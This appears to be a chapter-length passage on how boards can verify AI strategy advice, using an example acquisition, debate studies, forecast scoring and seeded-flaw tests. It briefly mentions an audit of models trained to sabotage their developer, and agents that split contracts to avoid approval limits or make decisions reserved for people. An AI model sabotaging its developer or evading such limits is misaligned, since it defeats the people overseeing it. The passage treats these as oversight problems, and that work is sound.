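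Most corporate strategy will fall outside the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. The list of those uses covers areas in which AI can affect people's safety or rights, including hiring and dismissal, individuals' credit scores, education, policing and critical infrastructure. It doesn't include recommending acquisitions, choosing markets or dividing a budget between divisions. A bad acquisition mainly hurts the buyer and its investors, whom the Act isn't designed to protect.

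The high-risk rules can apply to only part of a project. They do not apply if the coffee machine maker asks an AI system whether to close its Italian plant, but they generally will if it then uses AI to decide which workers to dismiss. The company would have to assign a competent person to oversee the choice of individual workers, but not the earlier recommendation that put all their jobs at risk.

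### Model risk at banks

In 2011, long before chatbots, two American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance telling banks to manage "model risk", the danger of losses from models that are wrong or misused. Regulators have since replaced that guidance, so it is a better guide to how supervisors first approached the problem than to what banks must do today.

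Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who are independent of a model's developers, know enough to find its weaknesses, and have enough influence to get it changed. An analyst at the coffee machine maker might spot a flaw in the valuation of the Brazilian manufacturer, but her challenge would achieve little if the chief executive could ignore it, as Kim ignored Park's.

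The guidance also covered the models that banks often buy from suppliers who keep the code secret. The regulators did not accept this secrecy as a reason to skip validation. They expected a bank that couldn't look inside a model to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the output responded, and on comparing the results with other models or data.

The 2011 definition of a model covered methods that turn data into quantitative estimates. If a bank used AI to value the Brazilian manufacturer at €100 million, the valuation would probably have counted. A page of prose recommending the purchase might not have counted, even if the board gave it more weight than the valuation.

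## Checking a recommendation without fully understanding it

People can sometimes be sure that an answer is right without understanding how anyone reached it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and that Alpöge published it before mastering much of the surrounding mathematics. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, said the proof was extremely likely to be correct and that no human understood it yet.

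Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step of a proof follows from the basic axioms and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel differs from Claude because it applies fixed rules literally instead of making statistical guesses. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Within a day, Lean's community had run several independent checkers and certified the proof. They also had to confirm that Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis and not some other statement, but no one had to follow all 17 million lines to do that.

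No such checker exists for a plan to buy a Brazilian manufacturer. There are no agreed rules for deciding whether one step of a strategy follows from another, and the outcome comes years later, happens only once, and depends partly on luck.

### How long a track record takes

A company could ignore the reasoning and judge its adviser by results, but this takes longer than most executives would guess. Suppose it wants to know whether an AI adviser is right 70% of the time or only 60%. It accepts a 5% chance of mistaking a 60% adviser for a better one, and it wants an 80% chance of recognising a 70% adviser. With p₀ = 0.6 and p₁ = 0.7, the number of decisions it needs is about

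n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)² ≈ 142.

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. At five major decisions a year, the company would need 28 years, plus the time it takes to see the results of the last few.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that every decision turns out clearly right or wrong, that all are equally hard, that the results are independent, and that the adviser stays the same. Acquisitions fit none of these assumptions well, and the supplier will replace the model many times in 28 years. To compare two advisers directly without knowing how good either is, the company needs about 280 decisions from each. Only large differences show up quickly. About 14 decisions are enough to tell an adviser that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time.

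The board therefore needs checks that it can finish before it knows the outcome, or that produce some results sooner.

### Writing down a view first

One easy check is for each director to write down a view before seeing the AI's. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a procedure for accountants that a board could copy. The accountant records her conclusion, the main evidence for it and her confidence from 0 to 100%, and the software hides the AI's answer until she has done so. Researchers use a similar sequence to measure reliance. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes how they compare a person's first and final answers to see how much the advice changed her answer.

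A director who starts with the AI's recommendation probably can't work out later what she would have thought without it, so memory is a poor substitute for the written note. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced both groups equally heavily, but the students admitted it and the agents largely didn't. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews had more influence on the 278 participants who saw them before the reviews than on those who saw them afterwards, and that people often underestimated that influence.

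It is less clear that writing down one's own answer first improves decisions. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to diagnose cases with an AI's help either from the start or only after giving their own answers. The doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered first and 85% when the AI went first. The last two scores did not differ significantly, but the AI-first group did clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone averaged about 87%, so the doctors who answered first may have kept too many of their own answers.

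In the trial, the doctors' answers also influenced the AI. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and the AI had been told to analyse the case independently before considering them. Even so, its diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen any. Directors should therefore write their views down and keep them out of the prompt.

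People can also become reluctant to change a view once they have written it down. In a small experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer, after allowing for whether the AI was right. Someone with a 50% chance of switching at one level of confidence would have a 37% chance one point higher. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) instead compromised, giving a weight of 0.55 to their own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. They moved towards the AI's number whether it was better or worse than theirs. If a director puts the chance of success in Brazil at 55% and the AI puts it at 90%, the board should ask which fact or assumption accounts for the gap rather than split the difference.

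### Scoring many small forecasts

A recommendation to enter Brazil implies many smaller predictions that the company can check within months. For example, monthly sales will pass 2,000 machines by March, and the largest retailer will renew its contract. If the model gives each a probability beforehand, the company can calculate its Brier score, the average of

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

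Forty such forecasts for each of five decisions would give the company 200 results a year, which seems enough to tell a 70% adviser from a 60% one in under nine months. But forecasts about one market tend to fail together, since a recession in Brazil would spoil most of them. If m forecasts have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

m ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 40 forecasts and a correlation of 0.2, that is about 4.5 per decision, or 23 a year, so the company would need six years instead of 28, which is probably still longer than it will use the same model.

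A model could also forecast machine sales well and still misjudge what the manufacturer is worth. Bad forecasting scores are therefore more useful to a board than good ones. If the model gave 20 events a 90% chance each and only 11 happened, the directors should also doubt its 90% estimate for the purchase.

### Arguing the other side

The board can also have someone argue against the recommendation. In a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, two equally capable AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person who may know much less than either decides which is right. Irving and his colleagues hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

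*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this with claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 507 participants on less familiar topics in science and technology. In both studies, people chose between two answers, then chose again after either a debate or a session with a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

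| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, only 49% of them still had it right at the end. The debate group in the later study improved more than the debate group in the earlier one, but it had more room to improve because it started below the 50% expected from guessing.

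The comparison also flatters debate, because no company would keep an adviser that was wrong half the time. From Rahman and colleagues' figures, people ended up right about 84% of the time after a correct single adviser and 37% after a wrong one. If the adviser is right with probability a, their expected accuracy is

0.84a + 0.37(1 − a),

which exceeds debate's 70.1% once a is above about 70%. Debate protects people from a bad adviser, but it also hides which side the AI would have recommended, which is useful information if the AI is good. A board could read both the recommendation and the case against it, though neither experiment tested that combination.

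In earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review, debate seems to help most when the debaters have documents that the judge hasn't seen. An acquisition fits this description, since AI agents may have read thousands of pages that no director has. But all these experiments used questions with known answers. Debaters arguing over whether to buy now or wait may both be able to make a good case from accurate facts.

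People did best when the researchers combined their separate votes. Groups that then discussed the debate became no more accurate, so directors might vote privately before the chair opens the discussion. Having a weaker AI model judge the debate is riskier. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

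A written critique is simpler to arrange than a debate. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 comments by human and AI reviewers on 82 papers from Nature's family of journals. The AI reviewers' comments were more often correct, significant and well supported than those of the top-rated human reviewers, and they identified valid faults that people had missed. But the AI reviewers' comments overlapped far more than the human reviewers' did. Since models share many of their errors, a company would probably gain more from adding a human critic than from adding a third model.

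A critique can also anchor its readers' judgments. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people who read the same AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are far too few to be conclusive, but directors can easily avoid anchoring by writing down their own views before they read the critique.

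### Checking facts and assumptions

People can check many of the claims in a board paper by looking them up. In a 2025 Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues examined how people and AI should share this work, using 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote of human raters 80.6%. When people judged the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. On those 280 sentences, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

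Accuracy rose again, to 91.3%, when the AI showed people the evidence it had found but not its verdict. Showing the verdict, with its reasoning and confidence, made people rely on it too much. So an analyst who doubts the 9% growth figure for Brazil should ask the model for the source and read it, rather than ask whether the figure is right. But as raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and help that steered them more strongly toward an answer made them less accurate.

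Assumptions are harder to check, because a paper may never state them. The Brazilian plan, for example, might depend on an unstated assumption that retailers will give the company shelf space. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI-written plans for writing tasks. Some had to identify the assumptions behind a plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without making the work more mentally demanding. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so directors may not choose the more effective exercise on their own. Doing both brought no clear benefit, so simply adding more checks may not help.

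Even a perfect fact-check covers only what is in the paper, so it would miss the manufacturer's tax dispute.

### Committing in stages and reserving decisions

When nobody can verify a recommendation, the company can commit less money at a time. The coffee machine maker could first sell through a Brazilian distributor, then buy a minority stake in the manufacturer with an option on the rest, and finally buy the whole business. Before each stage, the directors should write down what result would make them stop. Otherwise, executives who have already spent €5 million may find reasons to spend more. Working in stages takes time and adds expense, and a rival may buy the manufacturer in the meantime. Some decisions, such as closing the Italian plant, are hard to split into stages.

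A company can also decide in advance which decisions no AI system may make. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to disclose a list of such decisions and report every case in which an agent made one anyway. The coffee machine maker's list might include acquisitions, plant closures and changes to an agent's own spending limit.

A company should limit the total an agent can commit as well as the size of each transaction. If an agent needs approval only above €5 million, it can sign twelve contracts for €4 million each and commit €48 million without approval. Reserving a decision for people ensures that a person signs, but not that they judge the recommendation independently. The analysts chose their agent's favoured option 86% of the time, even though they were formally free to choose another.

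### Testing the people who approve

A company can test whether its approvers would notice a bad proposal by planting some. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies run these "seeded-flaw" tests, which would mix flawed proposals with real ones and measure the share of flawed ones that people override. They cite two precedents. The US airport security agency adds fictitious weapons to screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients.

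At the coffee machine maker, someone outside the review could alter an AI-written paper by moving a decimal point or deleting the mention of a known lawsuit, then reveal the flaw before anyone acted on the committee's vote. The test should also include sound papers, because a committee that rejected everything would catch every flaw. The company could then estimate how often its reviewers override wrong recommendations and how often they override right ones. It needs both figures to judge whether review improves its decisions.

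A handful of tests gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches flaws. If a committee catches 8 of 10 planted flaws, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. A test at Anthropic by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) was also small. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones, but an auditor who detected only 37% of such models would still have caught all three about one time in twenty. The researchers also hadn't trained the sabotaging models to hide what they were doing.

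Seeded-flaw tests probably overstate how much people would catch in ordinary work, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. The tests also include only the kinds of flaws that the person planting them has thought of.

### The Brazilian purchase

Suppose the AI's paper gives the purchase a 90% chance of success. As before, success would gain €100 million and failure would lose €300 million, so the purchase breaks even on average at a 75% chance of success.

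Before reading the paper, the five directors write down 55%, 60%, 70%, 75% and 85%. An analyst checks the market data and finds that demand is growing by 4% a year, not 9%. A team arguing against the purchase searches the agents' notes and finds the tax dispute, and the seller agrees to cover its cost. The directors then vote again in private, and their median estimate is 80%. If the company buys at once, its expected result is

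0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = €20 million,

with a 20% chance of losing €300 million.

Instead, the company spends €5 million on selling through a distributor for six months, with sales targets that it sets beforehand. Suppose half of the possible failures would come from weak demand and half from trouble running the factory. The trial exposes weak demand nine times out of ten, but it reveals nothing about the factory. It also misses its targets through bad luck 15% of the time when demand is fine. If the company buys only after a successful trial, its expected result is

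0.8 × 0.85 × 100 − (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.85) × 300 − 5 = €34.5 million.

The chance of the €300 million loss falls from 20% to 9.5%, but 8.5 points of the remaining risk come from the factory, which nobody has tested. Good sales figures might make the board forget this. A minority stake would let the company's engineers see how the factory runs before the company buys the rest. The trial costs €5 million and has a 12% chance of stopping a purchase that would have succeeded.

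The 80% estimate is still only five people's judgement. If the true chance of success is 70%, buying at once loses €20 million on average, but buying after the trial still gains about €12 million. Committing in stages therefore makes the company less dependent on a probability that nobody can verify. It doesn't help with options that the AI left out at the start, so the company could pass every stage in Brazil without learning that Indonesia was the better market.

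### The cost of refusing good advice

Every check gives people another chance to reject correct advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode the AI when it was right in 20.8% of trials and when it was wrong in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. At those rates, overrides would introduce 208 errors and prevent 97 over 1,000 decisions. Richer displays of the AI's advice didn't help people distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice.

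If all 1,000 were recommendations to buy, with the same stakes as in the Brazilian case, such reviewers would still be worth having. They would avoid 97 losses of €300 million, or €29.1 billion in total, and miss 208 gains of €100 million, or €20.8 billion.

Refusing to consult an AI at all can also lead to worse decisions. When the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial consulted it after giving their own answers, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A hospital that banned the AI to avoid the 12 declines would also give up the 52 improvements.

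Staff time matters less for large decisions. A hundred working days at €1,000 each cost €100,000, which is small compared with a possible loss of €300 million but twice the budget of a €50,000 advertising campaign. For a big purchase, the greater danger is that a thorough review produces many weak objections and the board rejects a good deal because the list is long. The directors can reduce that danger by asking what evidence would settle each objection. If a director believes that the manufacturer they plan to buy is about to lose its largest customer, somebody can call that customer. If she objects only that she can't follow the valuation, the board should hire someone who can before it counts her objection against the purchase.
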